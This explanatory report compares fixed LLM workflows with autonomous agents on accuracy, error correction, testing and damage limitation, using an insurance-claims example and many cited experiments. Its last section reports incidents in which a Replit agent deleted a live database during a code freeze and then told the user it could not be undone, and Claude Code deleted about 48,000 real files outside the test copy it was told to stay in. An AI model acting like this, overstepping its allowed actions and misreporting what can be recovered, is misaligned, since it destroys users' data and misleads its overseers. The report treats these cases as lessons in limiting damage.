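In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same 1,000 items. The average correlation between them was 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

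Choosing among models' answers cannot help when all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them, and no program that picks the best model for each problem, could have got more than 94.8% right. An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models would have put the joint failure rate at only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, but a designer who knows only how often two models fail together could overestimate how well a large panel will perform.

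Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same yes-or-no mistake:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two error rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. Suppose the insurer has a second model judge whether the policy covers the event, and each model is wrong on 5% of claims. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2.5 claims in 1,000, and comparing their answers catches 95% of the first model's mistakes. If the correlation is 0.3, both are wrong on about 17 claims in 1,000, and the comparison catches 66%. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.25 to 0.28 among 15 open models' judgements of true and false statements.

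Choosing the second model from another developer helps only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 within a family. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the activity was read another way. The lower correlation has little effect because the first term of the formula depends only on the error rates. A more accurate checker can therefore help more than one that differs more from the first model.

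### Outside checks and self-review

An outside check compares the output with something the model didn't write, such as a test, a database record or a *schema* (a description of the permitted format). Aksu prefers these checks because their mistakes depend on the specification, not on how convincing an answer looks. This matters most when the program keeps retrying, because each retry gives the model another chance to produce a wrong answer that the check misses. A judge that is swayed by confident writing will probably accept a wrong answer sooner than a database lookup will. Aksu also recommends counting a check that crashes or times out as a rejection, since the catch rate would otherwise drop whenever the servers were overloaded.

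The evidence that models can judge their own work is weaker. Althoubi tested whether voting works better when answers in which the model seems more confident get more weight. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and dataset reliably beat a plain majority vote. The weighting changed the result in only 1.5% of cases, and the new result was right in 56% of those. One sign of confidence, the probability the model assigned to its answer, predicted right answers when the model's reasoning was off and wrong answers when it was on.

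In the experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues, a note with the correct value helped agents, but a warning alone did not clearly help. A model seems to need new information to correct itself, and an outside check can supply it. For example, the message "The policy number doesn't exist" gives the model more information than "check your answer again".

Gorbett and colleagues describe a check for cases where no outside record exists. The program sends a model a statement and its opposite, each in a fresh call, and ordinary code compares the answers. At step 7, the two questions could be whether the policy covers the event and whether the policy excludes it. Two yeses reveal a mistake even when nobody knows the right answer. In text answers, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that two models had both accepted. The check missed the rest because the models also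 rejected the true opposite, so their answers were consistent.

Outside checks work better for some of the insurer's steps than for others. At step 1, code can look up the policy number and compare the name on the policy with the name in the email. At step 5, it can compare the total of the receipts with the amount the traveller claimed. At step 3, a schema can reject a claim type that isn't on the list, but it will accept "lost baggage" for a suitcase that was only late. At step 7, the answer is a judgement, so code has nothing to look it up against.

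Suppose the outside checks at steps 1 and 5 catch 99% of errors and raise no false alarms, while a moderate check, perhaps another model, has the 80% catch rate and 5% false alarm rate from before. If retries are independent, the results are:

| Checks on the model's five steps | Claims that come out right |
|---|---|
| None | 77.4% |
| Outside checks on steps 1 and 5 only | 85.6% |
| Moderate checks on all five | 94.6% |
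| Outside checks on steps 1 and 5, moderate checks on the other three | 96.6% |

Checking two of five steps almost perfectly prevents fewer errors than checking all five moderately well, because the three unchecked steps still fail 5% of the time each. An engineer who adds only checks that are easy to write will therefore leave most of the errors in place. Outside checks also miss mistakes in the specification they are based on. If the programmer wrongly believes that the limit applies before the deductible, the faulty program will pass a test based on that belief.

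### Matching the repair to the fault

Tools fail too, and trying again is not always the right response. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) compared several policies for handling failures on 100 invented tasks with simulated tools. They made the tools fail in different ways, for example by timing out, returning incomplete answers or supplying outdated information. They tested every policy on the same tasks with the same failure rates.

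| Policy | Tasks completed | With one repair attempt allowed (separate experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence without recovery | 70.1% | – |
| Repeat the failed call | 94.5% | 85.3% |
| Start again with a new plan | 93.8% | 88.2% |
| Choose a repair to suit the fault | 98.8% | 94.0% |

The policy in the last row classifies the fault, then repeats the call after a timeout, rewrites the inputs if the tool rejected them, or fetches new information if the old is out of date. With five repair attempts, all three recovery policies completed at least 99% of the tasks. Choosing the right repair mainly helps when attempts are scarce or expensive.

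Babu and Agrawal's fixed sequence had no way to recover from faults, so its 70.1% score is simply how often no fault occurred. The score doesn't measure how well a fixed workflow with recovery steps would do. The most successful policy was itself a fixed table, written in advance, that assigns a repair to each class of fault. A programmer could add the same table to the claims workflow.

Babu and Agrawal also had tools return plausible but wrong answers without any error message. Retries could not help because no error triggered them, and between 13% and 18% of outputs were wrong in the versions without a final check, compared with none when there was one. The tools were simulated and the correct answers known, which makes a perfect catch rate much easier to achieve than it would be in an insurer's office. In a small trial with a live model choosing the tools, all three recovery policies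 completed every task, so the trial could not rank them.

### Repair in workflows and in agents

Both designs can therefore correct errors, but they differ in who decides when to check for them. In a fixed workflow, a check runs on every claim because the code calls it. The programmer can measure its catch rate on old claims and use it in the formula. But the program can only make repairs that somebody wrote beforehand. If the model reads 108 euros from receipts that add up to 180, the total doesn't match the email, and the program has the model repeat step 5. If the photograph is too blurred to read, three more attempts will probably fail, and the claim goes to a clerk.

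An agent could ask the traveller for a better photograph, even if nobody had planned for that. It may also notice at a later step that an earlier result makes no sense, evidence that is lost when steps are isolated. But it may ignore that evidence, as agents did in most of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied. An agent's repairs are also harder to include in the formula, because the agent decides each time whether to check.

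The programmer can remove that choice by putting the check inside a tool. The payment tool could block payment unless the date check has succeeded and the receipts match the claimed amount. If it blocks a payment, it would return the reason to the agent, which would still choose how to fix the problem.

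## Experiments that compare fixed workflows with agents

Researchers need experiments to measure the rates that determine whether a fixed workflow or an agent gets more claims right. Ideally, they would give both designs the same model, tools and cases, and change only what picks the next step. Lwin and Kumar's experiment on COBOL programs comes close. Most other comparisons also change something else, such as how much of the procedure the model can see.

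### Translating COBOL under two kinds of control

Lwin and Kumar compared two versions of a system that translates COBOL programs into Python, one in which code controls the translation and one in which the model does. Both versions use the same models, prompts, tools and settings. Lwin and Kumar tested them on a standard suite of 382 COBOL programs, which average about 1,200 lines and come with their own tests.

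They repeated the translations with different random seeds and scored them in four ways. Accuracy is the average share of tests on which the translation gives the same output as the original. The success rate is the share of runs in which the translation doesn't crash and passes every test. The other two scores, the 5th percentile of accuracy and the average accuracy in the worst tenth of runs, measure how badly repeated runs of the same program can go.

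| Model | Who controls the steps | Accuracy | Success rate | 5th percentile | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 0.966 | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 0.964 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 0.969 | 0.910 | 0.962 | 0.956 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 0.964 | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.951 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Code | 0.961 | 0.872 | 0.951 | 0.943 |
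| Grok Code Fast 1 | Model | 0.958 | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.934 |

Fixed control did better on accuracy and on both worst-case scores with every model, but never by more than one percentage point. Model control had a higher success rate with every model, by 1.6 to 3.4 points, so the largest difference in quality favours the agent. Lwin and Kumar discuss this in their results but not in their abstract, which reports only that fixed control had comparable accuracy, better worst cases and lower cost.

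An agent can succeed more often and still have lower average accuracy if its failures are worse. If a fully successful run has an accuracy of 1, the failed runs with Claude must have averaged about 0.65 under fixed control and 0.56 under model control. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the figures are 0.66 and 0.43. A programmer who repairs failed translations by hand might prefer a system that fails more often if its failures are nearly right. An insurer should care more about the success rate if a single mistake in a claim is enough to make the payment wrong.

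The worst-case scores also suggest that the same programs fail each time. If every program failed in a tenth of its runs, with an accuracy of about 0.65 in those runs, the worst tenth would average 0.65 rather than 0.953.

The two versions differed most in cost. For the more complex groups of programs, a successful translation took 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens under model control and 400,000 to 700,000 under fixed control. Overall, fixed control used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. For programs that read and write files in sequence, each successful translation cost more than $140 under model control and about $40 under fixed control.

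The agent may therefore succeed more often partly because it does more work on each program. A comparison with equal budgets would let the fixed version make more attempts and use the tests to choose among them. But if the same programs fail each time, the extra attempts may not help much.

Lwin and Kumar give no margins of error for these scores, and a separate table of their test results contains a mistake. Its rows add up to 201 failed tests under fixed control and 208 under model control, but it lists totals of 154 and 174. Fixed control has slightly fewer failures either way. Lwin and Kumar expect its advantage to be smaller in work with less clear stages and tests.

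### Giving the model the whole procedure

*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference in favour of letting the model manage the steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 held customer-service conversations that each followed a flowchart. The flowcharts for travel booking and Zoom technical support had 14 boxes each, and the one for insurance claims had 55.

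In one version, the model received the whole flowchart at the start and tracked its own place in it. In the other, LangGraph, a framework for building such systems, tracked the model's place and gave it only the instructions for the current box. Claude Sonnet also played the customers and scored the finished conversations from 1 to 5 on five criteria. A score of 3 or less for task success counted as a failure. Each version handled 200 conversations per subject.

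| Subject | Failures, whole flowchart | Failures, LangGraph | Cost, whole flowchart | Cost, LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 11.5% | 24% | $0.103 | $0.077 |
| Zoom support | 0.5% | 9% | $0.076 | $0.054 |
| Insurance claims | 5% | 17% | $0.223 | $0.174 |

The version with the whole flowchart used 57% to 71% more tokens, because every request to the model included the flowchart. It cost only 30% to 40% more, since input tokens are cheaper than output tokens.

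A Claude judge may prefer text that Claude wrote freely, so Dennis and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rescore all 1,200 conversations. The whole flowchart did significantly better in 11 of the 15 comparisons (five criteria for each of three subjects), and LangGraph in none. The advantages in task success, accuracy of information and consistency remained in all three subjects. The advantage in how natural the conversations sounded almost disappeared, so the first judge was probably biased on that criterion.

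But the LangGraph version was not strictly fixed control, because the program made an extra model call at every fork in the flowchart to choose a branch. This routing makes each fork another uncertain step. The insurance conversations averaged 17.3 model calls and 26.4 turns, about half of them the agent's, which leaves about four calls per conversation for choosing branches. If each choice were right 97% of the time, about 11% of conversations would take a wrong branch somewhere, which is nearly the whole difference between the two failure rates for insurance.

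Dennis and colleagues found such errors. In some conversations, the program recorded the wrong type of claim at the start, so it asked the wrong questions and reached the wrong decision on coverage. A model that has the whole flowchart must also choose branches, but it does so while writing its reply, with the later steps available, and it can go back if it detects that it missed a question. In the insurer's ten-step program, code checks whether the policy covered the date of the event, so that branch adds no model call.

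The LangGraph version also gave the model less information about the procedure. Isolating each step worked in MAKER's puzzle because the model needed only the strategy and the current position of the disks. But in a conversation, the right question to ask now may depend on a decision that comes ten steps later.

Simulated customers make individual failures hard to interpret. Dennis and colleagues quote a LangGraph conversation in which a customer planning a trip for four says "Our budget is €2600" and later objects that this was the amount per person. They blame LangGraph for losing this detail, but the published excerpt doesn't show that the customer had given it. A customer in the other version might never have raised the objection.

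There were also no databases or payments, so the judges could score only the conversation. Dennis and colleagues accept that orchestration may still help when a system uses tools or a weaker model. Their results are good evidence against hiding the procedure from a strong model and asking it to choose each branch separately, but weaker evidence about workflows in which code makes the choices it can.

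### Programs that a model writes or fills in

Trooskens and colleagues tested *Compiled AI*, in which a model writes the program in advance, on 400 tasks that require calling the right function with the right inputs, using Claude Opus 4.5. The generated programs completed 384 tasks (96%). The other 16 failed when checked against known correct answers, before anyone would have used the programs.

Writing a program took 9,600 tokens, and asking the model directly took 552 per case. The program therefore uses fewer tokens in total after about 17 cases. After 1,000 cases it has used 57 times fewer tokens, provided one program can handle them all. For these tasks, Trooskens and colleagues compare the approaches' cost, speed and consistency, but not their accuracy.

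Trooskens and colleagues compared accuracy on 5,680 invoices, many of them poor scans. The generated program controlled the steps but called the model to read each document. They used the frameworks LangChain and AutoGen to run the same model on every invoice.

| Approach | Key fields correct | Line items correct |
|---|---|---|
| Code that searches for text patterns, no model | 20.3% | 59.7% |
| Generated program that calls the model to read | 80.0% | 80.4% |
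| Direct request to the model | 80.0% | 74.5% |
| LangChain | 80.0% | 75.6% |
| AutoGen | 77.8% | 78.9% |

Accuracy on key fields such as the invoice number and the total was almost the same no matter what controlled the steps. The model got about one in five of these fields wrong under every design, and leaving the model out gave far worse results. The generated program scored best on line items. Its median time was 2.7 seconds, compared with 6.3 for a direct request, but retries on about a tenth of the invoices raised its average to 10.3 seconds.

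Reading the receipts, step 5 of the claims process, is similar work. If the model misreads a fifth of the totals, the insurer needs a more accurate way to read them or a check on the results, because running the steps in a fixed order won't prevent or catch these errors.

Qi and colleagues used *LLM-as-Code*, their design with loops written in ordinary code, to build an agent that operates a computer through its screen. They tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three areas of OSWorld, a set of tasks in common desktop software, and compared its results with those on the public leaderboard.

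| Area | LLM-as-Code, up to 15 steps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the leaderboard, up to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 93.5% | 78.5% |
| Tasks across several applications | 80.0% | 60.2% |
| Operating system | 100% | 91.7% |

Qi and colleagues emphasise their overall score of 86.8%, against 80.4% for the best rival. These two figures can't cover the same mix of tasks, because no single weighting of the three areas produces both. The rivals' overall scores probably include the rest of the benchmark. Comparing scores within each area is fairer, and the differences are still large.

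But this was not a controlled experiment, because Qi and colleagues built their agent for these three areas, and its prompts and tools may differ from those behind the leaderboard entries. The gain may come partly from the coded loop and partly from the specialised design. The amount of work in a "step" may also differ, since a function in their system can make several model calls.

### Fixed pipelines against coding agents

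Software repair has the longest record of competition between fixed workflows and agents. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether coding agents, which many developers were then building, were necessary. Their program follows a fixed sequence. It prompts a model to identify the files likely to contain the fault, then the functions, then the lines. The model then writes 40 possible fixes, and the program tests them and chooses by vote among those that do best.

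With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 96 of the 300 problems (32%) in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from public Python projects, at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. It solved more problems than any open-source agent in a comparison with 26 agents. SWE-agent, using the same model, solved 18.3% at $2.53 per problem. Several commercial agents did better than Agentless, and the best of them solved 43%. OpenAI adopted Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and its o1 models.

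Errors also compounded inside this fixed pipeline:

| Stage | Problems still on course | Success rate of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Find the right files | 81.7% | 82% |
| Find the right functions | 58.3% | 71% |
| Find the right lines in at least one of four attempts | 56.3% | 97% |
| Write and select a working fix | 32.0% | 57% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it, and multiplying its four rates gives the final 32%. This is approximate because a fix can sometimes work in a different place from the one the developers changed. Agentless never returns to a file it has ruled out, whereas an agent that finds nothing wrong in one file can open another.

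The final check was also weak. Agentless had the model write tests to reproduce the reported faults, and for 213 problems it produced a test that did so on the original code. When Xia and colleagues applied the developers' own fixes, only 94 of those tests passed, so the other 56% would have rejected a correct repair. Agentless therefore relied first on the project's existing tests, and ignored the new test if no candidate passed it.

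Later results show that performance depends heavily on the model. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a more carefully filtered set of problems. With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 38.8% and SWE-agent 23.2%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a structured repair process called PatchPilot solved 53.6% and SWE-agent 33.6%. Mini-SWE-agent has roughly 100 lines of code and leaves most of the orchestration to the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it solved 76.8% and came within a percentage point of OpenHands, a much more elaborate agent.

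Agents now have the highest scores in software repair. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey since extended to 242 studies, reports that an agent using Claude Fable 5 resolves 80.3% of the problems in the harder SWE-Bench Pro. But the top agents also use the newest models, so Jiang and colleagues don't attribute the whole lead to the agents' design. When researchers tested both designs with the same model on the same problems, fixed pipelines did about as well and cost less. For instance, the fixed pipeline Agentless resolved more problems than the agent MASAI and cost about a third as much.

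Fixed pipelines could match or beat agents when models were poor at planning. Today's models plan much better, and agents now rank higher than fixed pipelines. It is less clear how a fixed pipeline would compare if it used an equally strong model.

### How errors spread among several agents

Agents in a team can check each other's work, but they can also pass errors to each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Single agents and teams had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget.

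| Arrangement | How the agents cooperate | Error amplification in traces | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | They work alone, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | They debate in rounds | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs them, and they also message each other | 5.1 | 45.2% |
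| Centralised | A coordinator hands out the work and checks it | 4.4 | 46.3% |

Kim and colleagues estimated the figure of 17.2 from the text in the traces, to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. When they counted failed tasks instead, they put the amplification at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent agents could not have failed 17 times as often as the single agent, which already failed 53% of the time. Once the researchers allowed for other differences, such as efficiency, error amplification in the traces had no significant effect on success.

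The three arrangements in which agents or a coordinator reviewed the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, but their success rates were about the same. When the total number of tokens is fixed, agents that use tokens on messages have fewer left for the task.

The averages also combine tasks with very different results. In financial analysis, a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each action depends on the last, a coordinator cut the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%, and independent agents reached only 17.0%. In one example, a team assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could finish the job in three turns.

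Most steps in the claims process need an earlier step's result, so they look more like the Minecraft task. Giving each step its own agent would add messages but let little of the work run in parallel. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower performance when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. However, models chose the actions in all five arrangements, so the experiment did not directly test steps that run in a coded order.

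### Why the results disagree

Whether fixed workflows or agents do better can depend on the outcome measured. In the COBOL experiment, fixed control had higher average accuracy, but model control produced more fully successful translations. Scoring only the final result can also hide a difference between the two approaches. If an agent skips the date check on a policy that happens to be valid, the traveller still gets 130 euros. A test of payments would count the claim as a success, while a test of the trace would count it as a failure. The benchmarks for coding agents score only the finished code, so guaranteeing the order of steps doesn't raise a workflow's score.

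The results also depend on what the researchers held constant. Lwin and Kumar kept the model and tools the same but let the agent use more tokens. Dennis and colleagues kept the model the same but showed it different amounts of the procedure. Even two agents with the same model can perform very differently if they have different *harnesses*, the software that supplies the model with tools, history and feedback. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* compares scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, for 20 models that had each run in at least three harnesses. The median difference between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 13.6 percentage points.

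That is about as large as the difference between LangGraph and the whole flowchart in travel booking or insurance. A comparison of one workflow with one agent can therefore reflect how well each was built as much as who controls the steps. Lwin and Kumar reduced this problem by building both versions in the same system.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, ran ten models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a more complex harness. On software repair, OpenCode helped less as models improved. But on more open-ended work, such as generating a whole code repository, only the stronger models could use its extra features reliably.

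Hu and colleagues then added features to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Structured tools for reading and editing files gave some of the most consistent gains, as did helper agents for specific jobs, such as comparing a program's behaviour with the original's. General-purpose helpers and compressed histories sometimes made results worse. Combining all the features raised two strong models' scores by 7.4 and 6.2 percentage points. The model still chose its next step in every version, so an agent can gain from more structure without a programmer fixing the order of its steps.

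The type of task explains much of the remaining disagreement. Fixed control did well on COBOL, invoices and function calls, where people could specify the work beforehand and check the results against known answers. Qi and colleagues accept that a model may need to direct exploratory work, such as research without known stages. The customer-service conversations fit this pattern less well, because the whole procedure was written down and the more rigid version still did worse. The flowchart fixed the order of the steps, but the model still had to judge which branch to take after a customer's reply, and in the LangGraph version it did so with access to less of the procedure.

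## How narrow scope helps with testing, tracing and limiting damage

An insurer might prefer a fixed workflow even if an agent settled just as many claims correctly. People who favour fixed workflows argue that staff can test them more easily, trace mistakes afterwards and limit the damage. Some of these advantages come from the fixed order of steps, and the rest come from *narrow scope*, meaning that a system accepts few kinds of case and can take few kinds of action. An agent that settles only delayed-baggage claims and can pay at most 500 euros has a narrow scope, even though the model chooses its steps. A coded program that logs in to the database as an administrator follows a fixed order, but a fault in it could do far more damage.

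### How many paths there are to test

The ten-step claims program has one path if it has no branches. Suppose programmers add six yes-or-no questions, such as whether any receipt is in a foreign currency and whether the loss exceeds the policy's limit. If every claim reaches all six questions and any combination of answers is possible, the program has 2⁶ = 64 paths. With twenty such questions, it would have 2²⁰, or more than a million, paths.

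But if every "no" sends the claim to a clerk, six questions give only seven paths, six ending with the clerk and one ending in payment. In a program without loops, $n$ yes-or-no branches give at least $n+1$ paths and at most $2^n$. A designer can therefore keep a workflow small enough to test by sending unusual claims to a clerk early, but this lowers its *coverage*, the share of real cases it can handle.

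Some fixed plans have too many branches for anyone to test every path. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a complete plan before each task began. The plans averaged about four branches for tasks that used well-defined tools, such as email and calendar functions, but about 40 for tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, because those plans had to allow for cookie banners, failed clicks and other surprises. Forty yes-or-no branches in a row could give over a trillion paths. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that did not run on a given attempt, so a few ordinary test runs would leave much of it untested.

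An agent has no written list of paths. If the claims agent has seven tools and takes ten actions, it could call them in about 282 million sequences, even before counting the inputs to each call. It will probably use very few of these sequences, but a tester can't know in advance which ones. The tester can check each tool separately, but then has to run the agent on a sample of claims and see what it does.

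The fixed workflow also needs sampling, because a model still reads the emails, and each path can receive an endless variety of them. Sixty-four test claims can show only that the code sends each combination of answers down the right path.

Testing each step alone also misses faults between steps. Suppose step 1 copies the date "04/03/2026" from an email, meaning 4 March, but the code at step 4 reads it as 3 April. If the policy ended on 31 March, the program rejects a valid claim. Both steps pass their own tests, because step 1 copies dates correctly and step 4 correctly compares whatever date it receives. A claim dated the 13th or later would stop the program, since there is no thirteenth month, but most claims from earlier in the month would be processed with the wrong date. Someone has to run the two steps together to find this fault before customers do.

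### How many clean runs are enough

If a system fails on a share $q$ of cases, the chance that $n$ independent runs contain no failure is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains how drug safety specialists use the same "rule of 3" for side effects that did not occur in a trial. After a hundred claims without a failure, the insurer can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3%. To show that the process is 99.9% reliable, it needs about 3,000 runs with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

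The test claims also have to resemble the real ones. Running the same 30 claims 100 times each gives 3,000 runs but reveals little about other claims. If the insurer switches to a new model, the old results no longer apply.

The $3/n$ rule works equally well for agents and fixed workflows, but a fixed workflow lets testers reuse more of their results. If the code is correct, 3,000 clean tests of each of the five model steps support the same 0.1% limit for the whole process as 3,000 clean full runs. This assumes that each step's test inputs resemble those it will receive in use, and that there are no faults between steps. If a programmer rewrites the instructions for the letter at step 9, only that step needs another 3,000 tests. A new instruction to an agent could change any of its choices, so testers would have to rerun whole claims.

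### Passing the same test more than once

A system that passes a test once may fail it the next time. To measure this, researchers use $\text{pass}^k$, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines as the probability that all $k$ runs succeed. For a set of $T$ tasks, where $p_t$ is the chance of completing task $t$ in one run,

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

The measure comes from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o completed 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks in a single run, but only 25% in all eight of its repeated runs.

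Newer models are also inconsistent. *E-Bench* (2026) gave agents multi-step tasks in realistic software products and counted a run as successful only if the changes to the data were exactly correct. The best model, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 74% of runs. When each task was run three times, it completed 59% of the tasks every time, completed 29% once or twice, and failed 12% every time. For GPT-5.5, the shares were 58%, 25% and 17%.

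The failures were concentrated in certain tasks, as in METR's repeated runs. If Kimi-K3's chance of success had been 74% on every task, it would have completed only 40% of them in all three runs.

The insurer settles each claim once, so the single-run rate predicts how many claims will come out right, while $\text{pass}^k$ indicates how far to trust a test the system has passed. But $\text{pass}^k$ is still an average, and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that it can hide changes in individual tasks, so the insurer should compare results claim by claim after an update.

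Better models have not solved this problem. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found only small gains in overall reliability. Outcomes still varied between runs, and many models did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. A fixed workflow keeps the same wording for the instructions at each step, but customers still describe the same loss in different ways.

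### A record of what happened and an explanation of why

An agent's trace can be as complete as a workflow's. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed a program between agents and their models to copy every request, reply and tool result without changing the agents. From such a record, an auditor could see that the claims agent paid the traveller without calling the date check.

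The record would not show why the model skipped the check. The auditor could ask the model, but its answer would be newly generated and might be wrong. Rerunning the claim might not help either, because the agent may call the check this time. In a fixed workflow, an engineer can rerun any coded step on its stored inputs and get the same result, so only the model's steps may vary.

Deciding which step was at fault is also hard. Chen and colleagues had experts examine 220 failed runs from three agent systems and name the responsible component and the decisive step in each. Before the experts discussed their answers, their agreement score was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

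The answer also depends on the definition of fault. Suppose the model misreads a receipt at step 5 and a later check fails to catch the error. Chen and colleagues would blame the check, because the claim could still have been corrected until then. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, look for the earliest mistake that caused the failure, so they would blame the misreading.

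Reading long traces by hand is slow, so researchers have tested whether models can do it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Zheng and colleagues used traces from that collection to test five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Found the responsible agent or component | Found the faulty step |
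|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, traces of about 9 steps | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Zheng and colleagues, traces of about 29 steps | 57–82% | 25–39% |

Recent models find the faulty step in about half of the short traces, but in well under half of the long ones. The percentages for the long traces are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests there were only 28 long traces, too few to rank the models.

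Complete records make faulty steps easier to find. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the share of faulty steps found fell from 30% to 17%. Letting the method rerun the system from suspect steps raised the 30% only to 33%. A model's internal activity may also contain information about errors that is missing from its answers. A simple classifier that Zheng and colleagues trained on the internal activity of a small Qwen model located the faulty step in 48% of the short traces, while the model's own answers were right in 13%.

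None of these experiments tested a fixed workflow on the same tasks, so they don't measure how much a fixed order helps. It should help because the insurer's staff know what each of the ten steps should return and can go through the trace until they find a wrong value. With an agent, they must also decide whether an unusual choice, such as writing to the airline, was a mistake. Faults between steps are still hard to assign in either design. For example, the staff could blame the misread date on the instructions for step 1 or the code for step 4.

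### When one step does most of the damage

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a software-development platform. He had been working with it for nine days, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, when it deleted the app's live database. Fortune (2025) reported that this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any changes to live systems.

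The size of this loss had little to do with how many steps the agent had taken. Lemkin could correct a badly written page the next day, but a single command deleted the whole database. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent had been told repeatedly not to make changes, yet it evidently still had permission to make them. With a read-only database account, the agent could not have deleted the data, whatever command it wrote.

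The agent also told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, and Replit did recover the data. The harm therefore depended on the agent's permissions and on whether anyone could reverse its actions, and the product rule includes neither factor.

Expected harm is the probability of each possible mistake times its cost, added up over all mistakes. If 22.6% of claims go wrong, as in the workflow with perfect code and no checks, and each of those costs 40 euros to put right, the expected cost is about 9 euros per claim. If the system also has a one in 100,000 chance per claim of deleting the policy database, at a cost of 2 million euros, that adds 20 euros per claim. Removing the system's permission to delete the database would then save more than eliminating every ordinary mistake.

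Such risks can be hard to see in an average. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time may cause a catastrophe in the other 1%. In their customer-service tests, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund, which is also the risk the insurer faces.

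The insurer can limit the damage without deciding the order of the steps. It can give the claims agent read-only access to the policy database and a payment tool that pays only into the account listed on the policy. The tool can also enforce spending limits. A limit of 500 euros per claim would not stop an agent stuck in a loop that paid 130 euros 1,000 times, so the insurer also needs a daily limit. A daily limit of 20,000 euros would stop that loop after 153 payments.

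A *staged commit* separates proposing a change from making it. The agent could put payments in a queue, and ordinary code could send them to the bank at the end of the day, after removing duplicates and comparing the total with a normal day's. Until then, a wrong payment is easy to cancel. Similarly, an agent that edits files can work on a copy, which replaces the original only after a person or a program has checked it.

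However, the separation has to be real. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a September 2026 case in which Claude Code was explicitly told to change only a test copy of a project. A special folder that pointed to another location led it outside the copy, and it deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds, which would have left anyone watching little time to intervene.

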